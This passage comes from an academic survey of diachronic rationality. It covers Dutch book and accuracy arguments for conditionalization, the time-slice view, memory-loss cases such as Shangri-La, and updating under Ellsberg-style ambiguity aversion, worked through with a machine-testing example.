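David Christensen raised a more general doubt in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (1991). Suppose a safety officer has a credence of 0.857 that the part is faulty and a mechanic has a credence of 0.4. A bookie can sell the officer a ticket that pays 1 if the part is faulty for 0.857, and buy the same ticket from the mechanic for 0.4. Together the officer and the mechanic are sure to lose 0.457. This shows only that they disagree, which need not make either of them irrational. It is not obvious why a sure loss for an agent's earlier and later selves together should show anything more.

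Dutch book arguments face the objections that real bookies are rarely so well informed and that a sensible agent could refuse to bet. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, treats such objections as complaints about a "dramatic device" that leave the arguments' underlying logic intact. We can look for that logic in the machine example. Before the test, the agent considers 0.857 a fair price for a ticket that pays if there is a fault and is refunded if the result is "sound". It could get the same payoffs by waiting for the result and paying 0.857 for an ordinary ticket if the result is "faulty". Under its plan, it would then consider that a terrible price. So its credences and its plan imply different values for the same arrangement.

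This partly answers Christensen, as long as we are judging a plan. An agent that plans to stay at 0.4 is one person with two conflicting attitudes at the same time, the plan and the conditional credence. If the agent had no such plan and simply found itself at 0.4 after the result, its conflicting attitudes would belong to different times, and the comparison with the officer and the mechanic would be much closer.

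The other replies are attempts to separate the argument for conditionalization from the argument for Reflection. Briggs does this with a "suppositional test", which distinguishes incoherence from mere self-doubt. By this test, we can ignore the Dutch book against the drinker but should take seriously the one against an agent that does not conditionalize. The drinker loses because she expects her own future judgement to be poor, and that expectation is reasonable. The agent with the machine has no doubts about its future judgement but has decided to ignore a test that it trusts.

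In *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, Anna Mahtani argues that the test sets too strict a standard for coherence and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. In *Dutch Books, Coherence and Logical Consistency*, she tries modelling incoherence on logical inconsistency, so that a set of bets reveals incoherence only if it would lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. The Dutch book for the probability axioms meets this standard, but the one for Reflection does not. She leaves open whether the one for conditionalization does.

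In *Reflecting on diachronic Dutch books*, Rescorla (2022) finds that a bookie needs infallible access to a person's credences to exploit their violation of Reflection, because the bets depend on what those credences turn out to be. The bookie does not need this access to exploit someone who follows a rule other than conditionalization. In the machine example, the bets depend on the part and on the word on the display, which anyone can check. The bookie still has to know the agent's rule, though, so this reply does not apply to van Fraassen's agent, who has no rule. In *Reflection and conditionalization*, van Fraassen (2023) describes Rescorla as weakening both the idea of a sure loss and the assumption that agents know their own minds.

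Rescorla has also removed the assumption that whatever the agent becomes certain of is true. An agent who misreads a display might become certain that the result was "faulty" when it was "sound". Lewis's original bets don't cover that possibility, so Rescorla constructed a Dutch book that does. Pettigrew (2020) then showed that Rescorla's Dutch book is a special case of a more general one, and extended the accuracy-dominance argument in the same way.

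These replies make a good case that an agent is irrational if it trusts a test but has decided in advance to ignore it. I think Christensen's comparison still counts against the bare claim that two credences at different times must cohere.

 Against a plan, the comparison is much weaker.

### From a good plan to a bad update

A rule of conditionalization might govern three things, and Pettigrew states a separate version for each. Plan Conditionalization concerns the plan the agent endorses for responding to each possible result. Dispositional Conditionalization concerns what the agent is disposed to do on seeing each result, whether or not it endorses doing so. Actual Conditionalization concerns the credence the agent actually adopts after the result it receives.

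The plan an agent endorses can differ from what it is disposed to do. An agent might sincerely endorse conditionalizing on the machine test and yet be so attached to its first opinion that it would stay at 0.4 whatever it read. Its plan is fine, but its disposition is flawed, and a bookie who knew the agent well could exploit that disposition to win 0.192 from it every time. Another agent might endorse ignoring the test, but then be too impressed by a "sound" result to stick to its plan. It ends up with the credence it should have, even though the accuracy argument rules out its original plan.

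The hardest case is an agent that endorses conditionalizing and is reliably disposed to do it, but on one occasion reads the result "sound" and keeps its credence at 0.4, perhaps because it was distracted. Before the test, its plan had the lowest possible expected error and no bookie could have counted on the lapse, so neither accuracy arguments nor Dutch book arguments show a fault in the plan or the disposition. Yet this is the clearest case of an agent ignoring information it had judged relevant, since it meant to use the information and did not.

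Pettigrew accepts that the arguments apply first to plans and dispositions, and only secondarily to actual updating. *All About Actual Accuracy Dominance* likewise presents the dominance theorems as results about Plan Conditionalization. To criticise the lapse itself, an assessor needs a further premise, for instance that an agent with a good plan should carry it out unless it has learned something else relevant. Maher leaves room for this kind of criticism, because he holds that actually making certain changes of credence can be irrational, even though he rejects Reflection and thinks its Dutch book argument is fallacious.

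No Dutch book or accuracy theorem establishes the premise, and defenders of the time-slice view, on which past attitudes do not bind an agent, reject it. Without the premise, an assessor has to show that the agent planned or was disposed to ignore the result. A single lapse is weak evidence of that. If the agent buys the test twenty times and keeps a credence of 0.4 after every result, a disposition to ignore the results becomes the more likely explanation, and the Dutch book argument then applies.

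## When dropping the information is excusable, and whether past judgements bind

An agent that reads "sound" on the display should run the machine, according to its credences and utilities at the time. But the agent may have replaced the part weeks later, and by then it may have found better evidence, learned that the tester was unreliable, or come to want something else. Using the result may also have turned out to be expensive, or the agent may have forgotten the result. An assessor can check each explanation against the agent's own credences and utilities, and some excuse less than they seem to.

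### Innocent explanations and how to check them

Suppose the agent runs a second, independent test of the same accuracy and gets "faulty". A "sound" result followed by a "faulty" one has probability 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.036 with a faulty part and 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.054 with a sound one. The agent's credence in a fault therefore returns to 0.036 / 0.090 = 0.4, and it should replace the part. After one "sound" result, a "faulty" one justifies replacing the part only if the second test is right more than about 85% of the time. Later evidence can also make the first result redundant. If the agent opens the casing and sees a crack, its credence in a fault will be the same with or without the first result. In either case, the assessor has to check that the new evidence arrived before the agent acted.

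The agent may instead have lost faith in the tester. Say it learns that the battery may have been flat, and that a tester with a flat battery shows either word at random. If it were sure of this, its credence in a fault should return to 0.4. If it only suspects it, the result still counts for something. Let d be the probability of a flat battery before taking the display into account. After "sound", the credence that the part is sound is

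(0.54 − 0.24d) / (0.58 − 0.08d),

which drops below 0.70 only when d exceeds about 0.73. A one-in-ten chance of a flat battery does not explain why the agent replaced the part. The assessor can also find out whether the agent checks the battery after every result or only after results it dislikes.

A change of goals can make the same result call for a different act. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, mention Saul, whose goals changed greatly on the road to Damascus. He might reasonably regard his earlier self as a competitor. In a less dramatic case, the agent might come to care much more about the people who work near the machine, so that a breakdown now has a utility of −400 instead of 0. Running the machine after a "sound" result is then worth only about 65.5, so the agent should replace the part. With the new utilities, neither result would make running the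 machine the better act, so an agent that already had these goals when it bought the test wasted the 5 it paid. If the change is real, it should also affect the agent's other choices.

Acting on the result might have been too expensive. After "sound", running the machine is worth 23.1 more than replacing the part, so the agent should replace the part if the paperwork or delay involved in running the machine would cost more than 23.1. But if the agent could have foreseen this cost, it may have been wrong to buy the test, because a known cost above about 14.5 brings the test's expected gain below its price. If the agent knew the cost would be between 14.5 and 23.1, it should not have bought the test, but having bought it and read "sound", it should use the result.

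If the agent says it forgot, the assessor needs to know how much it forgot. An agent that has lost every trace of the result is back at 0.4 and should replace the part. If it remembers that the result is in a drawer, it should look. By Good's argument about records, looking is worth 13.4 minus the trouble it takes. The agent may also have kept its confidence but forgotten the reason for it. *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz 2025) discusses someone who learned from a biologist that frogs have three livers and still believes it years later, though she has forgotten the conversation. If she usually forms such beliefs on good evidence, the fact that she has this one is some evidence that it is true. An agent that feels sure the part is sound, but doesn't remember why, can reason the same way.

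Genuine forgetting should also affect "sound" and "faulty" results about equally. If the agent forgets only the results that conflict with what it wanted to do, the assessor has reason to doubt the excuse.

### The road to Shangri-La

Conditionalization does not allow for forgetting. An agent that conditionalizes on E becomes certain of E, and a credence of 1 stays at 1 whatever else the agent conditionalizes on. In a 1991 example from William Talbott, someone is certain that she is having spaghetti for dinner tonight, and a year later she has no idea what she ate. If rationality requires her to conditionalize over her whole life, she has become irrational by forgetting.

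In 2003, Frank Arntzenius described a stranger case, in which the traveller's memory works perfectly. By law, nobody in Shangri-La may know which path they took to get there. The guardians toss a fair coin, and the traveller goes by the mountains on heads and by the sea on tails. If she goes by the sea, the guardians will replace her memories of the journey at the gate with memories of a journey through the mountains. If she goes by the mountains, they will leave her memories alone. She knows all of this in advance.

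Suppose the coin lands heads.

1. Before the toss, her credence in heads is 0.5.

2. On the path she sees the mountains, and her credence in heads rises to 1.

3. Inside the gate she remembers the mountains. She would have had these memories whichever way the coin landed, so they are no evidence about it. Arntzenius concludes that her credence in heads should now be 0.5.

Conditionalization instead requires her to remain certain of heads, because her credence was 1 on the path and she has learned nothing since that could lower it. This is odd, because a traveller who came by the sea would now have the same apparent memories and would be wrong to trust them. The traveller on the path also violates Reflection if she follows Arntzenius's advice, since she is certain of heads while knowing that her credence in heads will soon be 0.5.

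She could instead go back to her credence before the toss and conditionalize on everything she can now tell. Both outcomes of the toss give her mountain memories with probability 1, so the calculation is

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

Both calculations use the same formula, but the one that leaves her certain starts from her state on the path, which she can no longer check. *person moments make sense of anthropics*, a LessWrong post, denies that Arntzenius's cases require any belief change other than conditionalizing on evidence.

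The traveller's best plan also depends on when she makes it. In *Shangri La Variations*, Schwarz supposes that she can choose how her beliefs will change at the gate and wants them to be as accurate as possible. Let q be her credence, on arrival, that she came by the mountains. If she chooses before she is on either path, the expected squared error is 0.5(1 − q)² + 0.5q², which is lowest at q = 0.5. If she chooses on the mountain path, it is (1 − q)², which is lowest at q = 1. Schwarz accepts that she will regret the first choice as soon as she is on a path, but he sees nothing wrong with that, because new information often makes an earlier rational decision look bad.

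He gives similar advice to someone who came by the sea. In *What if I went by the Sea?*, he says that she should remain confident that she did if the guardians have altered only her memories. She knew that she would have mountain memories either way, so she should disregard them.

Something similar could happen with the machine. Suppose the agent relies on a log, and knows that a clerk changes every "faulty" entry to "sound" overnight and leaves the "sound" entries alone. On Monday the agent reads "sound" on the display, but by Tuesday it has forgotten the display and has only the log. The log entry is genuine, but it would be "sound" whatever the display had shown, so the agent's credence in a fault should be 0.4 and it should replace the part. An observer who saw both the display and the log could easily conclude that the agent had ignored a result available to it.

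### The argument that only the present counts

The traveller's difficulty arises because conditionalization ties her present belief to an earlier one. Defenders of the time-slice view reject all such ties. Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* states the view as two theses. According to Synchronicity, the attitudes an agent ought to have at a time do not directly depend on its attitudes at other times. According to Impartiality, its beliefs about its own attitudes at other times play the same role as its beliefs about other people's attitudes. The agent should therefore treat its opinion from last week like a colleague's, and trust it as far as it seems reliable.

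Hedden's argument from internalism has three steps.

1. Being rational means believing and behaving sensibly given one's perspective on the world.

2. An agent's perspective consists of its present mental state.

3. So what the agent ought to believe depends only on its present mental state. Its past attitudes matter only if they have affected that state.

Hedden calls this a very moderate internalism, since the agent need not be able to tell what mental state it is in. Other opponents of diachronic norms use a stronger premise, which Jennifer Carr's *Don't Stop Believing* (2015) calls time-slice internalism. On this view, whether someone is rational at a time depends only on the mental states she is then in a position to know about. Many internalists think that a deceived brain in a vat can be as rational as an ordinary person with the same experiences. If memory is treated like perception,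 someone with inaccurate memories could likewise be as rational as someone whose identical memories are accurate.

The argument depends on the word "present" in the second step. Carr points out that a person's rationality could depend entirely on her mental states and still depend on the ones she had last week. Schwarz replies that minds extend over time, so a rule about how a mind changes appeals to nothing outside it. Hedden's second step is plausible if an agent is wondering what to believe now, with only its present state to go on. It is much less plausible if we are judging how the agent's beliefs developed, which is what Schwarz thinks diachronic norms are for.

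Hedden also argues from puzzles about personal identity. A teletransporter scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and creates two perfect duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. Under conditionalization, the original's credences constrain a duplicate's only if the two women are the same person, so we would have to settle that dispute before saying what the duplicate should believe. Hedden thinks we only need to know the duplicate's present evidence. Schwarz agrees that identity should not matter, but he thinks we can ask how one belief state should develop into another even if the person does not survive the change. This seems a good reply to the puzzle, but he still has to say which changes the question applies to, and he admits that this is difficult.

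The time-slice view can still criticise some changes of mind. Hedden's example is Fickle Frank, a physicist who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours. Hedden can criticise Frank because he thinks that people with the same evidence ought to have the same beliefs, and Frank's evidence does not change. On this view, rational agents end up fairly consistent over time as a by-product of responding correctly to their evidence at each moment.

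But the assessor now has to say what the evidence supports, rather than compare the agent's later credence with what the agent once thought.

### Throwing evidence away

Carr's main objection to the time-slice view is that it permits an agent to throw evidence away. She imagines a man with strong opinions about whether capital punishment deters crime, who learns of a study that is evidence against them. He should become less confident, but he involuntarily discards the study, losing all his beliefs about it, and stays as confident as before. His beliefs now fit all the evidence he still has, so he does not count as irrational on the time-slice view. Carr considers his case a standard example of irrationality.

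Hedden could answer part of this objection. If the man had deliberately shredded the study to make himself forget it, we could criticise that decision by what he believed at the time, since an agent that meets the theorem's assumptions cannot expect to gain by giving up free information. But the man in Carr's example makes no such decision, and biases usually work without one, so the reply does not cover the cases that matter most.

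In Carr's second example, a woman's beliefs change completely and at random every minute or so. She says she is from Orlando, then from Paris, then from Guelph. Her beliefs are coherent at every moment, so the time-slice view has to count her as ideally rational. Carr thinks she is clearly doing worse than someone whose beliefs are stable. Even if we hesitate to call her irrational, that is enough to show that some norms apply over time.

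A third argument applies only if we accept interpretivism, the theory in philosophy of mind that a person's beliefs are whatever credences make best sense of how she is disposed to behave. On this theory, the same facts that make her count as believing something also make her count as rejecting its opposite, so she is always coherent within a single context at a single moment. If this is right, incoherence can only appear when we compare different times, and someone who rejects diachronic norms has no incoherence left to criticise.

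A norm against losing evidence seems to condemn even ordinary forgetting. Timothy Williamson objects that forgetting "is not irrational; it is just unfortunate". Carr replies that it is unfortunate in a way that matters to rationality, because it takes us further from the ideal, just as our inability to believe everything that follows from our beliefs does. She compares the norms of rationality to traffic laws. Drivers should not get speeding tickets, but those who do should pay them, and those who don't pay should go to their court hearing. Likewise, someone who has failed to stay coherent over time should still be coherent now. Carr also allows that conditionalization might apply only between episodes of forgetting, if forgetting is psychologically different from discarding evidence.

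Some losses of information may even be rational. Carr develops an example of Christensen's in which someone can replace her credences with those of a better-informed colleague. A coin is equally likely to be fair or to have a 3/4 chance of heads. One person learns how it landed and her colleague learns whether it is biased. She can swap her information for his, but she cannot have both. Carr measures accuracy by the expected squared error of their credences in the four combinations of coin and outcome. If the coin landed heads, the error is 0.48 if she keeps her credences and 0.275 if she takes his, so she should swap. If it landed tails, the errors are about 0.44 and 0.71, so she should not. An agent that appears to have dropped a result might have given it up for something better, though Carr thinks such trades arguably occur only in science fiction.

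### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Schwarz goes further and argues that an agent should sometimes keep a belief that its present evidence no longer supports. Suppose someone builds a perfect duplicate of the agent and its surroundings. If an agent's evidence consists only of its present experiences and apparent memories, the duplicate has the same evidence. An agent that follows its present evidence should then be about 50% confident that it is the original. But the agent knew in advance that the duplicate would exist, and never thought that this cast doubt on its own past. By Schwarz's principle that "Expected News is No News", it should therefore remain confident that it is the original.

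An agent that becomes unsure here will lose money. On Monday it buys, for $0.90, a ticket that pays $1 if it once went to school. On Saturday, now unsure whether it ever had a childhood, it sells the ticket back for $0.60. Such an agent could also calm its fears at will. If it had a worrying lump in its neck, it could have someone make 100 duplicates of itself whose lumps were all harmless, and then become confident that its own was harmless.

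One could reply that only genuine memories are evidence, and that the agent remembers its childhood while the duplicate only seems to. Schwarz answers with a case in which one of three chests contains a treasure, and the agent thinks each chest is equally likely to contain it. An experimenter opens the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If the agent sees the treasure, the experimenter puts the agent overnight into the state it would have been in if the chest had been empty. So on Wednesday the agent will seem to remember two empty chests whatever happened. If only its genuine memories count, its credences should be as follows:

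| Where the treasure is | What the agent genuinely remembers | Credence in the blue chest |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Red and green both empty | Close to 1 |
| Red | Green empty | 1/2 |
| Green | Red empty | 1/2 |

The credence in the blue chest starts at 1/3 and rises in every case, to an average of about 2/3. This violates the martingale property, and a bookie could exploit it. Schwarz instead advises the agent to stay at 1/3 for each chest. The agent knows that its beliefs on Wednesday will not reflect what it saw, so it should update as if it had seen nothing. An agent that expects someone to tamper with its memory can therefore have good reason to disregard a result.

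Schwarz admits that most of his cases are far-fetched, but one is ordinary. Someone watches two apples go into an empty box and one come out. She should think that one apple is left, which requires her to have kept the information about the first two. Schwarz thinks that if she now says there are five, something has gone wrong. A defender of the time-slice view could say that this depends on whether she still remembers the two apples. Schwarz replies that an ideally rational agent would remember, though he accepts that people with limited memories may be rational to forget things they are unlikely to need.

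Michael Titelbaum, in *Continuing On* (2015), suggests a reason for stability to matter even when the evidence stays the same. Reasoning takes time, and it breaks down if its starting points change along the way. In the machine example, the agent has to read the result, combine it with what it knows about the tester, and compare the two acts. If its opinion of the tester shifts for no reason between the second step and the third, it may reach a conclusion that none of its opinions ever supported, even though it was coherent at every moment. This explains why arbitrary changes are bad in the middle of an inquiry, but it gives less reason to object to a change long after the agent has finished reasoning.

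### Why the past might only seem to bind

If there are no diachronic norms, we need another explanation for why people who act inconsistently over time seem irrational. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, offers one, using two game shows. In the first, a contestant chooses between box A, which contains a skiing holiday, and box B, which contains a beach holiday. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts a $50 voucher in box B. A moment later she changes her mind and takes box A. She gets the skiing holiday without the voucher, when she could have had both.

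In the second show, she would rather stay on a ranch than go on a cruise, and there is a five-in-six chance that the ranch holiday is in box B. She puts the voucher there, but the ranch holiday turns out to be in box A, so she takes that box and again loses the $50. Only the first sequence seems irrational, even though both have the same structure and each choice was reasonable when she made it, as long as she thought in the first show that she probably wouldn't change her mind.

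Doody's explanation is that the first contestant could have hidden her mistake. If she had taken box B, she would have looked like someone who knew what she wanted. In the second show, everyone knew the odds and saw what was in the boxes, so the contestant had nothing to hide. Doody argues that because people depend on cooperation and nobody wants an unpredictable teammate, we have come to want a flattering and plausible story about ourselves. Given that desire, the first contestant acted against her present goals when she took box A, and we can criticise her without appealing to any norm that applies over time.

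This desire can give way to more important ones. Doody's example is Sartre's student, who joins the army to fight the Nazis and later goes home to care for his mother. We forgive him more readily because the stakes are high, months have passed, and the decision may have changed what sort of person he is. Sarah Moss, whom Doody quotes, observes that we are most inclined to condemn changes of mind that are quick, unreflective, repeated or strategic. She thinks these may not be real changes of mind.

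Doody's account predicts that we will judge the agent in the machine case harshly if it reads "sound" in front of its colleagues and then replaces the part, because running the machine would have made the purchase look sensible. The account also implies that an agent that doesn't care how it appears may have done nothing wrong. Doody discusses such an agent, an asocial alien, and argues that we should distrust our feeling that it is irrational, because our intuitions developed for dealing with one another.

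Doody admits that his evolutionary story is speculative, and he leaves open whether diachronic norms exist. His account also fits changes of preference better than cases of lost evidence. The man who discards the study on capital punishment can tell a flattering and plausible story in which he has always held the same view. He still seems irrational, so a concern for appearances cannot be the whole explanation.

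Easwaran and Stern take a middle position. They accept Christensen's comparison between an agent's successive selves and separate people, but think both can be under pressure to cohere. This pressure exists when the selves or people share a goal and can coordinate, and the more they do both, the stronger it is. One person's successive selves usually meet both conditions. Someone with a serious memory disorder may not, in which case she isn't required to be coherent over time.

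Because groups can meet the same conditions, coherence with one's past self can conflict with coherence with other people. Easwaran and Stern imagine Angela, a chemist, a Lutheran and the leader of a political party. Her laboratory, church and party disagree with one another. If she conditionalizes perfectly from one meeting to the next, she will fit in less well with each group. She might do better overall by letting her opinions vary depending on which group she is with. Easwaran and Stern do not say how she should weigh these demands, but suggest that people in her position may need to say, if asked, that an opinion is only temporary.

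In the machine example, suppose the agent belongs to a safety committee that has agreed to assume a 40% chance of a fault until it has two test results. After one "sound" result, the agent still assumes 40% and replaces the part. It has departed from its own earlier judgement to act with the committee. The assessor would need evidence that the committee made this agreement and that it covered this decision.

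### With the result and without it

Suppose the agent read the result "sound", has none of the excuses above except perhaps forgetting, and has a credence of 0.4 that there is a fault when it replaces the part. The positions differ mainly over an agent that no longer has the result.

| Position | The agent still has the result | The agent has lost every trace of it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionalization over a whole life | Irrational | Irrational |
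| Hedden | Wrong if its present evidence supports a credence of about 0.07 | Nothing wrong with its present belief |
| Carr | Irrational | Short of the ideal, but should still be coherent now |
| Schwarz | Irrational | An ideal agent would have kept it, but a limited one may have been right to let it go |
| Easwaran and Stern | Under pressure to update if it still shares its earlier self's goals | Under no pressure if it could not have kept the result |

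Titelbaum's point applies most clearly to an agent that loses the result while it is still working out what to do.

Even when the agent still has the result, Hedden's verdict can differ from the others. Suppose the agent trusted the tester to be right 90% of the time, but its evidence had only ever supported 55%. By its own earlier judgement, its credence in a fault should be about 0.07 after the tester reports "sound". By Hedden's standard, it should be about 0.35, and replacing the part is correct. So if the time-slice view is right, the assessor has to ask whether the agent's earlier opinion of the test was justified.

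If the agent has lost the result, the assessor can look at how it lost it. Easwaran and Stern point out that someone who expects to forget may have good reason to take notes. Suppose the agent reads "sound" and knows that it will forget before it has to act. With a note, it will run the machine instead of replacing the part, so the note is worth 23.1 to the agent. If writing one would take almost no effort and the agent doesn't do it, it has made a bad choice by the beliefs and goals it has at that moment, so even a defender of the time-slice view can criticise it.

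## Agents whose attitude to uncertainty makes information unwelcome

An agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free information before it chooses, but other agents may. Someone who dislikes not knowing the odds, or who gives extra weight to the worst outcome, may foresee that hearing some piece of news will lead them to abandon the plan they now think is best. If they refuse the news, or hear it and keep to the plan, we cannot criticize them on the basis of the value-of-information theorem, because it does not apply to them.

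Daniel Ellsberg drew attention to the first attitude, aversion to ambiguity, in 1961. He called uncertainty ambiguous when the agent's information about the odds is scarce, unreliable or conflicting. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), who survey the large literature that followed, describe ambiguity aversion as ubiquitous in the real world.

### The three-colour urn

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the agent doesn't know. Someone will draw one ball at random, and the agent can bet on its colour for a prize with a utility of 90. The agent ranks bets by their lowest chance of winning across all possible compositions of the urn. This is a simple case of maxmin expected utility, a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989.

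| Bet | Lowest chance of winning | Highest chance of winning | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 30 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 | 30 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 60 |

The agent prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single set of credences fits both preferences. The first requires red to be more probable than black. Yellow adds the same probability to both bets in the second pair, so the second preference requires black to be more probable than red.

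Now suppose the agent wins automatically if the ball is yellow. If it is not yellow, the agent learns this and then bets on red or black. Before the draw, planning to bet on black amounts to choosing "black or yellow", so that is the better plan. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the chance of red becomes 30 / (30 + b), where b is the number of black balls in the urn. This chance could be anything from 1/3 to 1.

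| Black balls in the urn | Chance of red, given "not yellow" | Chance of black, given "not yellow" | Overall chance of winning if the agent keeps to black | Overall chance of winning if it switches to red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 30 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Red now has a chance of at least 1/3, while black may have no chance, so the agent prefers red. But if it always responds to the news this way, its plan becomes "red or yellow", the bet it ranked lower.

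The preference changes because yellow no longer hedges the agent's bet on black. While both colours win, the agent's chances don't depend on how the 60 balls divide, since fewer black balls mean more yellow ones. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, its chances do depend on the division. Switching to red is a loss only by the agent's earlier ranking, since the switch improves its chances if the urn holds fewer than 30 black balls.

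The conflict disappears in a second game, identical except that yellow wins nothing. The agent then plans to bet on red and still prefers red after the news. But after hearing "not yellow", it is in the same position in both games, because the ball is red or black and it wins by naming the colour. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, conclude that an agent cannot keep both of its original preferences if it treats the last choice as the whole problem. Such an agent must choose the same colour in both games, although it had planned black in the first and red in the second.

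### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A naive agent plans to bet on black, does not foresee that it will change its mind, and switches to red on hearing the news. This can cost it money whatever the colour of the ball. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) gives an example that we can adapt to this urn. Suppose the agent can have a "red or yellow" ticket for nothing, or pay 5 to play the first game. It expects the game to be worth 60 in the worst case, so it pays. It then switches to red, and so has paid 5 for the same "red or yellow" bet it could have had for nothing.

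A sophisticated agent predicts the switch, so if it can choose whether to hear the news before betting, it declines the news and bets on black. This information aversion would lead it to pay up to 30 to avoid the news, since it values betting in ignorance at 60 and betting after the news at 30. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who preferred not to look at the available data ought to be embarrassed. They also find it odd that ambiguity has this effect, because the usual reason for worrying about ambiguity is a lack of reliable information.

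Edward McClennen defended a third policy, resolute choice. A resolute agent hears the news and bets on black anyway, because that was its plan.

| Agent | Conduct in the first game | Worst-case chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Hears the news and switches to red | 1/3 |
| Sophisticated | Declines the news and bets on black | 2/3 |
| Resolute | Hears the news and bets on black | 2/3 |

The sophisticated agent does as well as the resolute one only if it can avoid the news without a penalty. If it has to hear the news, it will switch to red like the naive agent, although it will have predicted the switch.

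Siniscalchi argues in *Two out of three ain't bad* that the sophisticated agent does not object to information itself. Declining the news ensures that it will make its second choice by its original preferences, so the agent is trading the value of information against the value of commitment. An agent that could bind itself to any plan would never be worse off with information, because it could plan to do the same thing whatever it heard.

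Siniscalchi gives a variation in which the news is useful. In terms of this urn, the agent must choose between a "red or yellow" bet and a "black" bet. Without the news, its best choice is "red or yellow", with a worst-case chance of 1/3. If it first learns whether the ball is yellow, it can plan to take "red or yellow" if it is and "black" if it is not. This plan wins on any black or yellow ball, so it raises the worst-case chance to 2/3. A resolute agent carries out the plan and gets the whole benefit. But a sophisticated agent knows that on hearing "not yellow" it will think red is safer than black and take "red or yellow" after all, so its worst-case chance stays at 1/3 and the news is worth nothing to it.

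This variation can also help an assessor tell a resolute agent from one that wasn't listening. In the first game, both bet on black. In Siniscalchi's version, an agent that wasn't listening takes "red or yellow" whatever the news is, while a resolute agent takes "black" when it hears "not yellow". The resolute agent has used the news, even though its choice conflicts with the ranking it would reach by updating every possible composition.

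### Updating so as to keep the plan

On this account, a resolute agent acts against its current ranking. Hanany and Klibanoff avoid this by changing how the agent updates. They require only that the agent's chosen plan still be optimal when it is time to act, and they achieve this by applying Bayes's rule to some of the compositions and discarding the rest.

In the first game, the version of their rule that discards the fewest compositions keeps only those with at least 30 black balls. After the news, black has a chance of at least 1/2, while red's chance may be as low as 1/3, so the agent prefers black, as it had planned. In the second game, where yellow wins nothing, the rule keeps only the compositions with at most 30 black balls, and the agent prefers red. The agent therefore holds different sets of beliefs in the two games after the same news.

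Hanany and Klibanoff show that the agent can't always avoid this by keeping just the composition with exactly 30 black balls in both games, which would make it indifferent between red and black. Suppose that after the news the agent can also choose a lottery ticket with a known 60% chance of winning the prize. Its best plans are the same as before. To keep to red in the second game, it must now believe that red has at least a 60% chance, which means there are at most 20 black balls. To keep to black in the first game, it must believe there are at least 45. No composition satisfies both. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) extends the approach to other models of ambiguity aversion and to models based on regret.

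Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the agent's beliefs about the urn now depend on what it would have won if the ball had been yellow, even though it knows the ball was not yellow. They think beliefs should change only in response to facts. They also call the procedure circular, because the agent has to know which act was best before it can update its beliefs, and we normally update our beliefs to find out which act is best.

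They show the oddity by adding a fee. Suppose the agent can pay before the draw to make yellow a winning colour. If the fee is 25, paying it and planning to bet on black is worth 60 − 25 = 35 in the worst case, while not paying and betting on red is worth 30. So the agent pays, and bets on black if the ball is not yellow. If the fee is 35, the agent does not pay, and bets on red. Its choice between red and black therefore depends on a cost it can no longer change, which economics students are taught to ignore.

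Siniscalchi replies that the fee determines only which of the two games the agent plays, and that its behaviour would differ between the games in the same way without the fee. But he has his own doubts about this kind of updating. Suppose there are 30 red balls and at most 30 black ones. If yellow wins, "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" both have a worst-case chance of 2/3, so the agent may reasonably plan to bet on black. To keep to that plan after the news, it has to rule out every composition except the one with 30 black balls. If yellow wins nothing, it plans to bet on red and need not rule out any. After the same news, the agent is therefore certain about the urn in one game and uncertain in the other. Siniscalchi considers this a serious drawback of keeping the agent consistent, because ambiguity is supposed to depend on what the agent knows.

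These objections are more serious for Hanany and Klibanoff's agent than for a resolute agent that updates every composition and then bets on black because it had planned to. The resolute agent's beliefs depend only on the facts. But it needs a reason to treat its plan as binding, and a defender of the time-slice view will say it has none. Updateless decision theory also tells agents, including those that maximize expected utility, to keep to their earlier plans.

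### Whether the urn is an argument for expected utility

In 1988, Peter Hammond and Peter Wakker each treated difficulties like these as reasons to accept expected utility. Hammond's argument relies on dynamic consistency and on consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen.

1. The agent prefers red when yellow wins nothing. By dynamic consistency, it must still prefer red after hearing "not yellow" in that game.

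2. After the news, the outcomes still possible are the same in both games. By consequentialism, it must prefer red in the game where yellow wins as well.

3. By dynamic consistency again, it must have preferred "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" before the draw.

An agent with Ellsberg's preferences rejects the conclusion, so it must give up one of the two principles. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow 2019) reports Wakker's result that free evidence can be unwelcome under any theory that allows violations of Savage's sure-thing principle. According to this principle, if two acts have the same outcome in some states, that outcome should not affect which of them we prefer. Ellsberg's agent violates the principle because the outcome when the ball is yellow affects its preference. Wakker's result assumes sophisticated choice. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that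 evidence is never unwelcome if agents choose resolutely, though they think the reason is rather trivial.

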